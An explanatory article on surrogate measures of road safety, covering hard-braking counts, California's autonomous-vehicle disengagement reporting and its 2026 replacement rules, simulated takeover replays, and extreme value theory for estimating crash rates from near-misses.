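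The difficulty is that only 37 of the 279 crashes and near-crashes were impacts. The evasive manoeuvre that defines a near-crash will often exceed the thresholds for braking or swerving, so part of the correlation of 0.60 follows from the definitions. Only one of the 279 events involved an injury, according to *Crash and Risky Driving Involvement Among Novice Adolescent Drivers and Their Parents* (Simons-Morton, Ouimet and colleagues, 2011). The study is useful evidence of which teenagers will have close calls, but not of which are most likely to die.

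Mao and colleagues used actual crashes and many more drivers. Of 3,440 people in SHRP2, 810 had at least one crash, though many of these were minor. The team found that the best threshold for identifying the riskiest drivers depends on how many drivers one wants to find. A company that can coach 1% of its drivers should use different thresholds from one that can coach 20%.

For each target, the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest precision, the share of flagged drivers who really had crashed. Adding event rates improved precision by 6.3% to 26.1% over a model that used age, driving history, personality and similar information. Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* explains that braking was more informative than rapid starts. The improvement is useful, but the older kinds of information already provided much of the precision. Because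 the event rates covered each driver's whole time in the study, the model sorted drivers by crashes they had already had.

The AAA study followed 2,774 older drivers for a year and compared their rapid decelerations with their vision, mental abilities and driving comfort, but not with crashes. No vision measures and few cognitive measures were significantly related to braking rates, contrary to two earlier studies. The researchers thought their participants might have been too healthy for such links to appear. They concluded that decelerations at 0.35 g may be useful as a proxy, alongside factors such as sex and driving environment, and called for more work on the threshold.

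Insurers have far more data but publish less of it. Progressive said that, in over 12 billion miles of customers' driving, hard braking was one of the most predictive variables for future crashes. The Claims Journal report gives no effect size, so outsiders can't tell how much hard braking adds to predictions based on age, mileage and past claims. Cambridge Mobile Telematics' *How Telematics-Driven Context Can Help Price Insurance and Reduce Auto Crash Risk* calls hard braking highly predictive "when viewed in aggregate", but notes that drivers brake hard for many reasons. The company sells such data, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

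Distraction is one reason drivers brake hard. Milliman, an actuarial firm, warned that drivers who use their phones are likely to brake hard more often, so an insurer that scores the two habits separately would count some of the same risk twice. Whether hard braking causes crashes or is only a symptom of phone use hardly matters for setting a premium, but it matters a great deal for preventing crashes, because a driver could learn to brake more softly and keep using the phone. The same question applies to Tesla's Safety Score, which also counts hard braking.

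### Two ways to miscount

Hard braking can be a sign of danger, but it can also prevent a death. Suppose a child runs into the road. A driver who brakes at 0.8 g and stops a metre short adds one hard-braking event to the count, but a driver who is looking at a phone and hits the child without braking may add none.

Even hitting a pedestrian may not register as hard braking. When a 1,500 kg car strikes a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, conservation of momentum implies that the car slows by only about 0.7 m/s. A device that measures the change in speed over one second would record 0.7 m/s², well below even the New Jersey threshold. The crash would count only if the driver braked hard afterwards, and it would then count the same as a late stop at a traffic light.

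A simple model shows when these errors matter. Let N be the number of emergencies a driver meets and q the share in which the driver brakes in time. Assume that every other emergency ends in a crash without braking, and let B be the number of hard brakes in ordinary driving. Then:

hard brakes = B + N × q

crashes = N × (1 − q)

Suppose two drivers each meet 100 emergencies and, for simplicity, never brake hard otherwise. The attentive driver brakes in time in 99 and crashes once, while the drowsy driver brakes in time in 90 and crashes ten times. The drowsy driver has 9% fewer hard brakes but ten times as many crashes.

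If the drivers instead differ in N, the number of emergencies they meet, hard braking does track crashes. An attentive driver who meets 50 emergencies instead of 100 has half the hard brakes and half the crashes. This may help explain why hard braking can show which roads are dangerous. Thousands of drivers use the same segment, so differences in their attention largely average out, while the number of emergencies varies from place to place. But q can differ a lot between individual drivers, or between a human and an automated driving system.

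The 100-Car study showed that crashes in which the driver never reacts are common enough to matter. Sleepy drivers are an obvious concern. In the on-road experiment reported in *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, an instructor had to make an emergency stop in 13 of 33 drives by people who had gone a night without sleep, and in none of the drives by rested people.

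A hard-braking counter in that car would have correctly marked the sleep-deprived drives as dangerous, but only because the instructor braked. Driving alone, the same people might have crashed without braking hard first. In an ordinary car, an automatic emergency brake can intervene as the instructor did. If it prevents a sleepy driver from crashing, it adds a hard-braking event to the record. Switching it off would remove the event but allow the crash. A developer who treats hard braking as a fault to eliminate, as Uber did when it suppressed emergency braking in its test cars, can therefore lower the count while making the car more dangerous.

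Information about the road ahead would help to separate good braking from bad. With radar data, an analyst can calculate the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) when braking began. If the car braked at 5 m/s² when only 1 m/s² was required, braking that hard was unnecessary and may have endangered the driver behind. If 5 m/s² was required, the braking was right, and the analyst can check earlier data to see whether the driver should have noticed the danger sooner. Phone and wheel-speed data make hard braking easy to count, but they don't include information about the road ahead.

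## Disengagements and human takeovers of automated vehicles

From September 2014, California required every company testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report its disengagements, the switches from automated to human control. The legal definition stood in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations. A disengagement was a shutdown of the autonomous mode, either after a detected failure of the technology or because safe driving required the test driver to take immediate manual control. (For cars without a driver, the second reason was that somebody's safety required the shutdown.)

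Once a year, companies reported the cause of each disengagement, who initiated it, the kind of road, and how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo had 21 disengagements over 628,839 miles in 2020, or 29,945 miles per disengagement. Outsiders tended to read such figures as the distance a car could drive before it needed a human to take over, and so as a ranking of the companies.

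### What moves the number apart from danger

A simple model shows what is wrong with that reading. Let u be the number of situations per million miles in which the software would crash if left alone, c the share of these in which the test driver takes over in time, and w the number of takeovers per million miles that weren't needed. If the company reports everything:

disengagements = u × c + w

crashes with the test driver aboard = u × (1 − c)

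Anyone deciding whether the car can do without a driver needs to know u, but w may be many times larger. Suppose two companies have equally good software, with u = 10, and their drivers catch nine of the ten. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, which adds 191 unneeded takeovers. The second tells its drivers to wait, which adds 41. The first reports 5,000 miles per disengagement and the second 20,000. If the second company's drivers catch only eight of the ten, it has twice as many crashes, but its miles per disengagement rise slightly, to about 20,400.

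Routes affect disengagement rates just as much. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that cars driving mainly on motorway-style roads are likely to have fewer disengagements than cars on crowded city streets. Suppose the same software disengages every 20,000 miles on freeways and every 2,000 miles downtown. A company that splits its test miles equally between the two would report about 3,600 miles per disengagement. If it moved to 90% freeway driving, it would report about 10,500 with the same software.

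Software that recognises its own limits can also have a worse disengagement record than software that doesn't. If a car detects mud covering a sensor and hands control to the test driver ten seconds before a junction, the company has a disengagement to report. If the car fails to detect the mud and drives on, the company has nothing to report unless the driver notices and takes over.

Finally, companies had to decide when safe operation "required" a takeover. The state did not require standard terms for causes. Apple divided its disengagements into software disengagements and manual takeovers, according to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023). *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines a disengagement as a failure that requires a human to take over, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which ran the scheme, later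 described the rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. The text of the rule falls between these two descriptions, so companies could report very different numbers for the same driving.

### Disengagements beside crashes

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined 145 crashes of supervised automated cars in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. In 119 of them (82%), the car was still in autonomous mode. In the other 26, the narrative in the crash report showed that the system had disengaged just beforehand. Most of these crashes therefore did not involve a late attempt to take over, although one would expect many to if disengagements were crashes that a driver had narrowly prevented.

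*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* covers 621 disengagement reports and 128 crashes in California between 2014 and 2018, or about five reports per crash. Using this as a crash-to-conflict ratio of the kind Hauer proposed for junctions would be a mistake. If the San Francisco pattern is typical, most crashes happen without a disengagement, so a company could eliminate disengagements and still have most of its crashes.

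*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) looked at the causes of 41 disengagements in Californian crashes between 2015 and 2019. The person in the car initiated 19 (46%) as a precaution, and 16 (39%) were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. None came from a problem with the car's perception, hardware or software. Some of these disengagements were missing from the annual disengagement reports, even though a crash followed.

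The companies wrote the descriptions that study used, and they had little reason to blame their own software. Still, the result casts doubt on treating disengagements as a count of software failures. A crash can also follow a takeover that the driver made too late, or one that made things worse, and a short written narrative rarely shows which happened.

### The case for keeping the figure

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* still calls the Californian data one of the most reliable public long-term sources on these systems. For years outsiders had few other figures for comparing companies. Crash reports were public too, but a company with a few hundred thousand test miles might have only a handful of crashes.

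The case for using disengagement rates is stronger when tracking one company over time, since its definitions and instructions to drivers may stay roughly the same. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) analyzes disengagements as engineers analyze repeated machine breakdowns. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo and Cruise each had about one disengagement per 10,000 miles. Waymo's rate in 2020 was about one per 30,000 miles, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts its more recent rate at one per 60,000.

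Chance can't explain the first of these improvements, because the 95% range for Waymo's 2020 figure, based on 21 disengagements, is roughly 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the disengagement rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the software hasn't changed. Routes also change as the software improves. Once a company removes the driver on the streets its cars handle best, the remaining supervised miles are harder, so its figure could worsen even if its cars are improving. A sixfold improvement probably reflects some real progress, but the reports don't show how much.

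### California's new rules

The draft testing rules that the California DMV opened for comment in April 2025 still contained a section on disengagements. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies objected that test drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, and that disengagements had the least direct connection with safety of the measures under discussion. They preferred to report system failures and immobilised vehicles. The department agreed and dropped the requirement, because disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

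California finalised the rules on 28 April 2026, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech reported. The California DMV's two *Order to Adopt* documents, one for test vehicles and one for vehicles in public service, set out the replacements. In the table, Level 3 means a system that drives itself but may need the person in the driver's seat to take over.

| Measure | What counts | Test vehicles | Vehicles in public service |
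| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement (old rule) | Shutdown of autonomous mode after a failure or because safety required it | Yearly | None |
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Monthly, with a test driver | Quarterly, mainly Level 3 |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly, without a driver | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
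| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s and sheds at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly | Only in the permit application, for the previous 12 months |
| Miles driven | Autonomous miles on public roads | Monthly | Quarterly |

Some provisions applied immediately and others later, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The test-vehicle reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day the state finalised them, the reporting duty began on 26 August 2026, so by early October there was very little data for judging the new measures. The rules may not last, as Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have promised legal action and that leading state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

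### Which old faults remain

The system-failure report keeps roughly the part of the old definition that covers detected failures and drops the part that covers takeovers required for safety. This removes a lot of noise. But under the coding in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, few if any of the 41 disengagements that accompanied crashes would have counted as system failures. The state would still learn of those crashes, which companies must report separately, but not of similar takeovers that ended without contact, which are the near-misses a proxy is supposed to capture.

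Companies still have to interpret the definition. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post and the test driver grabs the wheel, one company might report a malfunction while another might call it a design limit. The rule helps by listing standard causes, such as software, hardware, weather and other road users, which the old reports lacked.

Test drivers still affect the count, because companies must report a failure only if somebody took over in response to it. Routes affect it too. Companies must give the location of each failure to within about 11 metres, but they report their miles only as totals for each vehicle. An analyst can therefore see that a company's failures cluster downtown without knowing how many of its miles were driven there. Miles per system failure will be nearly as easy to misread as miles per disengagement.

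Immobilisations are more objective, since a car blocking a lane is hard to dispute, but they measure obstruction better than danger. They include a car that stops because its software is uncertain, but not one that runs a red light. They also seem to exclude a stuck car that carries on after advice from a remote assistant, although the report includes an option for cars moved by a remote assistant's command.

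The braking report is the most interesting of the three because it lets an analyst check whether the car needed to brake as hard as it did. It must state what kind of object the system braked for, including "no recognized object", and the distance and closing speed at the time. Phone data lack this information about the road ahead.

The department narrowed the braking threshold after comments, partly because counting harmless manoeuvres might mislead the public. As a result, an emergency stop for a child on a 25 mph street is not reportable. Stops made by the test driver are not reportable either, because the rule covers only braking by the automated system. If the software fails to brake and the driver brakes instead, the event is either recorded in the failure report or not reported at all.

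### Miles per intervention in supervised cars

California's rules apply to Levels 3 to 5. They do not cover Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as the one Tesla sells to car owners, which steer and brake while the owner remains responsible. As of late 2026, the state therefore does not require a count of interventions for these cars. Any "miles per intervention" figure comes from a company or from owners, who choose their own definition of an intervention.

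These figures have all the problems of miles per disengagement and a few more. Owners decide where to switch the system on, and many will switch it off before a junction they know it handles badly. Unlike test drivers, they aren't trained and don't follow one set of instructions. Some counts include only "critical" interventions, so each owner has to guess what the car was about to do.

The distance between interventions is also a poor guide to crash risk without an estimate of how many interventions prevented a crash. American drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles. If owners intervene every 1,000 miles and one intervention in 100 prevents such a crash, the software alone would crash every 100,000 miles, about five times as often as people do. If one in 1,000 does, the software would crash every million miles, about half as often as people.

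An owner who hasn't needed to intervene for months may watch the road less carefully and fail to intervene when necessary. The crash rate of the car and owner together could then rise even as miles per intervention improve.

### What would have happened without the takeover

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* tries to convert disengagements into crashes. It treats Waymo's one disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to one potential accident per 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes that between 2% and 8% of disengagements would have ended in an accident. It then compares the result favourably with a human rate of 2.1 accidents per million miles. If the true share were above about 13%, the comparison would come out the other way. It also leaves out accidents in which nobody takes over, which were the large majority in San Francisco. (The paper's arithmetic needs checking elsewhere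 too. For a fleet with no deaths in 7.14 million miles, it gives an upper bound of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles, but the rule of three gives 42.)

The share is so hard to establish because the takeover destroys the evidence. Once the driver brakes, nobody can observe whether the software would have braked half a second later. Engineers try to fill the gap by replaying the event in simulation:

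1. They load the recorded positions and speeds of everyone involved at the moment of the takeover.
2. They let the same version of the software carry on driving, without the human's input.
3. They simulate how the other road users would have responded.
4. They repeat the run many times with different responses, and count the share of runs that end in contact.

If p₁ is that share for the first takeover, p₂ for the second, and so on, then:

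expected crashes without a driver ≈ actual crashes + p₁ + p₂ + …

This improves on counting takeovers, because a needless one adds almost nothing to the sum. Suppose a company has 50 takeovers per million miles, of which 45 had a 1% chance of ending in a crash and five had a 60% chance. The drivers then prevented about 3.5 crashes, nearly all of them in those five events. (The actual crashes need replaying as well, since the driver's takeover may have caused some of them.)

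The third step is the weakest. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s might be 24 m from the point where its path crosses a cyclist's, while the cyclist is 12 m from that point and riding at 5 m/s, so both would arrive in 2.4 seconds. The test driver takes over and brakes. In a simulated replay where the software doesn't slow the car and the cyclist doesn't react, they collide. If the simulated cyclist instead brakes at 3 m/s² after one second, the bicycle stops almost 3 m short of the crossing point. The recording doesn't show which replay is right, because the real cyclist was responding to a car that had already begun to brake.

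The simulated car also soon leaves the path that the real one took, so engineers have to generate what its cameras and other sensors would have detected from there. Engineers can check the simulator by replaying real close calls in which nobody took over and seeing whether it reproduces the known outcome. A company that later removes its drivers can also compare the predicted crash rate with the actual one, at least for common minor crashes.

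The California DMV's new rule requires companies to report every system failure that led to a takeover, whatever a simulated replay predicts about the outcome. This is sensible when the same company writes the driving software, the simulator and the report. It also means that a harmless failure counts the same as one that would have killed somebody.

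## Estimating crash rates from near-misses with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory (EVT), the statistics of rare extremes, estimates a crash rate from a collection of near-misses, whereas a simulated replay estimates whether one particular takeover prevented a crash. EVT treats a crash as a near-miss in which time-to-collision (TTC) reaches zero. Analysts fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it past zero. The part beyond zero gives an expected crash rate, even if nobody crashed during the recording.

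Civil engineers were the first to use extreme value theory. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a sea wall. The builders may have only ten years of sea-level records but need a wall that will hold for a hundred, so they use the highest recorded levels to estimate how much higher the water could rise.

TTC gets smaller as danger grows, so analysts negate it. A TTC of 2 s becomes −2 s, 0.5 s becomes −0.5 s, and contact is at 0.

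EVT estimates the crash-to-conflict ratio from the near-misses themselves, whereas Hauer's model takes it from junctions with good crash records. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists this as a main advantage of EVT. It also gives the main assumption, which is that closeness varies smoothly enough for the curve to continue past the closest near-miss observed.

### The closest call in each block

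The older method, block maxima, has four steps:

1. Divide the recording into blocks of equal length, such as an hour.
2. Keep the lowest TTC in each block and put a minus sign in front of it.
3. Fit a generalised extreme value distribution to these values.
4. Calculate the probability that a block's value exceeds zero, and multiply it by the number of blocks in a year.

The distribution in the third step is:

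P(highest value in a block ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ sets where the closest call of a typical block lies, and the scale σ sets how much blocks differ. The shape ξ sets how quickly very close calls become rarer. (When ξ is 0, the term with the square brackets becomes e^(−(z − μ)/σ).) Contact is at z = 0, so:

crash risk per block = 1 − exp(−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Analysts use this distribution because the highest of many independent values tends towards it for most kinds of underlying data, much as the average tends towards a normal distribution. The match is only approximate in short blocks, which biases the estimate. Long blocks leave few values to fit, since 100 hours of video contain 100 one-hour blocks but only 25 four-hour ones.

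### Every call closer than a threshold

Block maxima waste data. If the two closest calls of the week happen in the same hour, the analyst keeps only one of them. The alternative, called peaks over threshold, keeps every encounter closer than a chosen limit:

1. Choose a threshold u, such as −1.5 for a TTC of 1.5 s.
2. Count the encounters per hour that are closer than this.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to how far they go past the threshold.
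4. Calculate the share that would reach zero, and multiply it by the hourly count.

The distribution, with its own scale σᵤ, is:

P(value > z, given that it is above u) = [1 + ξ(z − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ)

For example, 100 hours of video might contain 26 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 s, and the fit might give a scale of 0.35 s and a shape of −0.1. The share of these encounters that end in contact, which is the crash-to-conflict ratio for this threshold, is then [1 − 0.1 × 1.5/0.35]^10, or 0.37%. From video that contains no crashes, the analyst can therefore estimate about 0.1 crashes per 100 hours, or one per 1,000 hours.

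*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the two methods on post-encroachment times (PETs) from 4,189 lane changes. A threshold that kept the shortest 5% of these times would leave 209 values, whereas taking the shortest time from each of 40 blocks would leave only 40.

The drawback is that the analyst has to choose the threshold. Ordinary driving influences the fitted curve if the threshold is too loose, and too few values remain to fit it if the threshold is too strict. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes the usual practice of trying several thresholds and looking for a range where the curve's estimated shape stays constant. The choice often relies on experience.

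*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) instead estimates the threshold from the data. It fits one distribution to ordinary conflicts and a generalised Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and finds the point where the model should switch from the first to the second. The analyst no longer has to choose the threshold but does have to choose a distribution for the ordinary conflicts, and the study compared five.

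### Why the shape parameter matters so much

The table shows how the predicted number of crashes changes when only the shape parameter varies. It assumes one-hour blocks, a location of −2 s, a scale of 0.4 s and 12 hours of traffic a day.

| Shape ξ | Crash risk per block | Crashes per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 75 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 29 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 4.3 |
| −0.15 | 0.01% | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

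When the shape ξ is negative, the curve ends at μ − σ/ξ. At ξ = −0.2, that is −2 + 2 = 0, the point of contact. With any shape below −0.2, the curve ends before contact, so the model gives crashes zero probability.

The curves are hard to tell apart where there are data. The median hourly minimum TTC is 1.85 s if the shape is 0 and 1.86 s if it is −0.2. In the worst hour out of twenty, the minimum falls to about 0.8 s with a shape of 0 and 1.1 s with a shape of −0.2. An analyst with a few dozen hours of video has only a handful of such extreme values for deciding between 29 crashes a year and none.

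Real data have the same problem. Songchitruksa and Tarko's 2006 paper, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, applied the theory to right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. Their longer report for Indiana's transport department, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, gives the fitted values for one junction. They took the two shortest PETs from each 15-minute block over nearly eight hours, 62 in all. The fit gave a location of −4.674 s, a scale of 1.209 s and a shape of −0.237 (standard error 0.061).

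With 12 hours of traffic a day, those values imply about one crash every two years. Raising the shape parameter by one standard error while holding the other parameters fixed gives 27 crashes a year, and lowering it by the same amount gives none.

That exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, because errors in the shape and scale partly offset each other when the analyst fits both together. But in the threshold example above, even 100 close calls would leave a 95% range from about a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. Narrowing this to a factor of two would take roughly 1,100 close calls, which at 26 per 100 hours means about 4,200 hours of video, or nearly a year of daytime traffic. Counting crashes would take just under two years to give the same precision, after about eight crashes. EVT would halve the time in this case, which is useful, but it would still take far longer than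 the promised afternoon to judge a junction.

The gain is larger where close calls are more common. In a simulation, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that a few weeks of PETs would give confidence intervals comparable to those from three years of crashes. But three years of crashes at one junction gives an imprecise estimate. If there were three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would run from 0.6 to 8.8.

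### Predictions beside crash records

Songchitruksa and Tarko compared their estimates with four years of crash records and reported a promising relationship, but they described the estimates' large variance as the method's current problem. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018), in *TRUST-ME*, consider those estimates hard to validate because of this variance. Most crash records will agree with a prediction that has a very wide range, so agreement is weak evidence that the method works.

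How researchers select near-crashes can also distort an estimate. Nilsson and colleagues point to an earlier study of rear-end collisions that had selection bias and inconsistent radar data that made a large share of its measurements unusable. If the recorded near-crashes come from a different kind of driving than the crashes, the curve can predict the wrong crash rate even when the statistics are sound.

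Tarek Sayed's group at the University of British Columbia has tried to make the estimates more stable with Bayesian hierarchical models. The group fits these models to several junctions at once, assuming that the junctions' parameters come from a common distribution, so data from the other junctions contribute to the estimate for a junction with few close calls.

For instance, the data from one junction might give a shape of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.1, while the shapes at similar junctions average −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives:

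pooled shape = (−0.05 × 100 − 0.15 × 400) / 500 = −0.13

The standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.045. With the location and scale from the table, the estimated crash risk per block also falls, from 0.32% to 0.03%. This is a great improvement if the junction is like the others, but if it is unusually dangerous, the new estimate leaves out most of the risk. That matters because finding unusually dangerous junctions is a main reason for measuring conflicts.

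Crash records could show which is the case, but these studies cover few places. *A cross comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* tests several Bayesian versions of both methods on crash frequencies at four junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. A model that ranked four junctions at random would get the order right one time in 24.

Recent work covers more places but doesn't always predict crashes. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used trajectories from automated vehicles at 28 sites along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They included close approaches to kerbs and medians. Most earlier models left these out, even though leaving the road causes many severe crashes. The model's area under the curve was between 0.75 and 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

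This shows that the model ranks moments by risk well, but the area under the curve would be the same if every predicted risk were ten times too high. The study also defines crash risk as the probability that TTC falls below a critical threshold, so its predictions are not rates of actual contact.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* applies extreme value theory (EVT) to simulated traffic. It cites earlier studies in which EVT predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression did. In a simulation, however, the closest near-misses depend on how the simulated drivers behave in emergencies, the situations for which driver models have the least real data.

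### Which measure of closeness to extend

An extreme value model assumes that two encounters with the same value of a surrogate measure are equally close to a crash. Time-to-collision (TTC) does not satisfy this assumption, because at the same TTC a driver who is closing faster has to brake harder.

The brake threat number corrects for this by dividing the braking a driver needs by the maximum the car can achieve. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², an encounter with a TTC of 2 s scores 0.16 at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 0.78 at 25 m/s. At a score of 1, braking alone can no longer prevent contact, so analysts extend the curve to 1 rather than to the moment of impact.

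Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that measuring closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave more robust results than measuring closeness to the collision itself. A larger field test led to the same conclusion, and Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, report that the choice of measure significantly affected what the data implied. Because both measures were applied to the same driving, a developer free to choose between them afterwards could pick the one that gave a lower estimated crash rate.

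Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used data from 250,000 km of human driving to compare collision estimates based on the brake threat number with crash statistics. They found the estimates reasonable for rear-end collisions. At the American rate of reported crashes, drivers would average only 0.3 crashes of any kind over that distance, too few to check the estimates against crashes in the test itself.

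The fit also depended on how many events the researchers included. When they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. The researchers considered this plausible because these were trained test drivers.

Morando gives a similar explanation in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*. Contrary to the general expectation, his model showed cars at higher risk with adaptive cruise control than with a human in control, which he attributes to unusually cautious human drivers in the comparison. Both explanations may well be right, but neither study can rule out that the method was wrong. Testing the method directly would require a group of drivers whose crash rate is already known.

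Even the brake threat number depends on a forecast, normally that both vehicles will keep their present acceleration. This is too pessimistic when a car cuts in and then speeds up. In simulated cut-ins, Åsljung found only a quarter as many failures when the number was calculated afterwards from the vehicles' actual motion.

Åsljung also proposes using EVT to monitor automated vehicles after launch, so that a company can withdraw unsafe software before crashes accumulate. In simulation, this monitoring greatly reduced the risk. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) has since applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo Cars, using a more systematic way to choose the threshold.

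Adding a second variable can also help. *Defining Traffic Conflict in Nonlane-Based Traffic Conditions* combined TTC with the sideways gap between vehicles at four Indian junctions where drivers don't keep to lanes, which significantly improved the risk assessment. Other two-variable models add a measure of severity.

### Changing conditions and clusters

The block maxima method assumes that conditions are the same in every block, but traffic changes through the day. For example, half the hours at a junction might be busy, with a location of −2 s, and half quiet, with a location of −2.5 s. With a scale of 0.4 s and a shape of −0.1, a busy hour has a crash risk of 0.098% and a quiet one 0.006%. The average is 0.052%, so an analyst who filmed only busy hours would predict nearly twice as many crashes as there are.

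Analysts can let the model's parameters vary with traffic. At the Indiana junction described above, the most extreme near-misses were closer when crossing traffic was heavier. Including that traffic in the model raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 15, when an increase of about 2 would have been statistically significant. The estimated shape parameter also rose from −0.237 to −0.180. This adjustment works only for conditions that the recording covers, so eight hours recorded in dry weather can't be used to estimate how people drive there on ice.

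Another problem is that when a queue backs up across a junction, slow cars leave the crossing point just before other cars reach it, producing many very short PETs with little danger of a serious crash. Songchitruksa and Tarko saw no perfect solution, because leaving these events out would make a congested junction look safe and keeping them all could exaggerate the risk. They used the time each car spent at the crossing point as a stand-in for its speed and filtered out some of the slowest cars.

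Such close calls also come in clusters, but the basic method treats them as independent. If 100 close calls came from 20 queues, with five nearly identical events in each, they would contain about as much information as 20 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the clusters would not notice that the true 95% range was far wider than the factor of ten calculated earlier.

One remedy is to keep only the closest near-miss in each cluster. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a study of signals that give pedestrians a head start, instead keeps all the data, modeling how each extreme PET depends on the one before it.

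### Drivers who never react

A near-miss usually ends without contact because somebody braked or swerved. Critics can therefore object that a curve fitted to near-misses mainly shows how well people react, and doesn't apply to drivers who can't react, such as those who are asleep.

Suppose the junction with one predicted crash per 1,000 hours has 200 encounters an hour, and that in one encounter out of 200,000 a driver never reacts and nobody else gets out of the way. These encounters add another crash per 1,000 hours, so the true rate is double the prediction. But 100 hours of video have a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the model would then fit the data just as well as before. If the curve for attentive drivers ended before contact, as it would here with a shape parameter below about −0.23, the model would predict no crashes at all, even though drivers who never react would still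 cause one per 1,000 hours.

How much this matters depends on the share of crashes in which the driver never reacts. That share is part of the wider dispute over whether near-crashes and crashes have the same causes. With enough data, some inattentive drivers would appear among the near-misses because the other road user avoided the collision. But the driver ahead can rarely do much to avoid a rear-end collision.

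An automated vehicle could have the same weakness. If a car braked early for everything it detected, its curve would be reassuring but would omit any pedestrian it failed to detect, unless another sensor recorded the encounter. Åsljung warns that the estimate will be biased if the measure doesn't register every type of situation that could end in failure. He also notes that people drove all the vehicles in his field data, so the method still needs validation on automated ones.

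Andrew Tarko, who counts an encounter as a conflict only if it results from a failure, proposed a different model in 2018. It uses the Lomax distribution, which makes room for very slow reactions. The reasoning starts from a driver who has failed to notice a danger and has a constant chance λ per second of noticing it. The probability that the delay lasts longer than x seconds is then e^(−λx). The value of λ differs from one conflict to the next, and if it follows a gamma distribution, the average over all conflicts is:

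P(delay > x) = (1 + x/θ)^(−k)

The parameters k and θ describe how λ varies between drivers. If a driver has s seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable, the probability of a crash is (1 + s/θ)^(−k). With s = 1.5, θ = 0.5 and k = 5, the probability is 1 in 1,024. If every driver had the same λ and the average delay were unchanged, the probability would be about 1 in 163,000. Nearly all the predicted crashes therefore come from the few drivers who are slowest to notice.

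The Lomax distribution is a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of 1/k, which is always positive. Its tail therefore can't end before contact, so the model never predicts zero crashes. Fixing θ in advance also makes the estimate more stable. In this example, 100 conflicts would determine the crash probability to within a factor of about four, compared with a factor of ten for the earlier threshold model.

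That stability comes from the model's assumptions, not from additional data. If drivers' chances of noticing don't follow a gamma distribution, or θ is wrong, the estimate can be precise and still far from the true crash rate. The model includes drivers who take a very long time to react, but 100 conflicts would contain almost none of them, so their predicted number depends mainly on the assumed distribution.

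## How severity separates crash counts from deaths

Even a perfect estimate of the crash rate leaves out the number of deaths per crash. Only about one reported crash in 200 kills anyone. Whether a crash is fatal depends on how fast the vehicles are moving, how they collide, who is hit and whether the people inside are wearing seat belts.

### Delta-v

Delta-v is the change in a vehicle's velocity caused by an impact, and it is one of the best predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. If two vehicles of mass m₁ and m₂ collide along the same line and stay together, the first vehicle's delta-v is:

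Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

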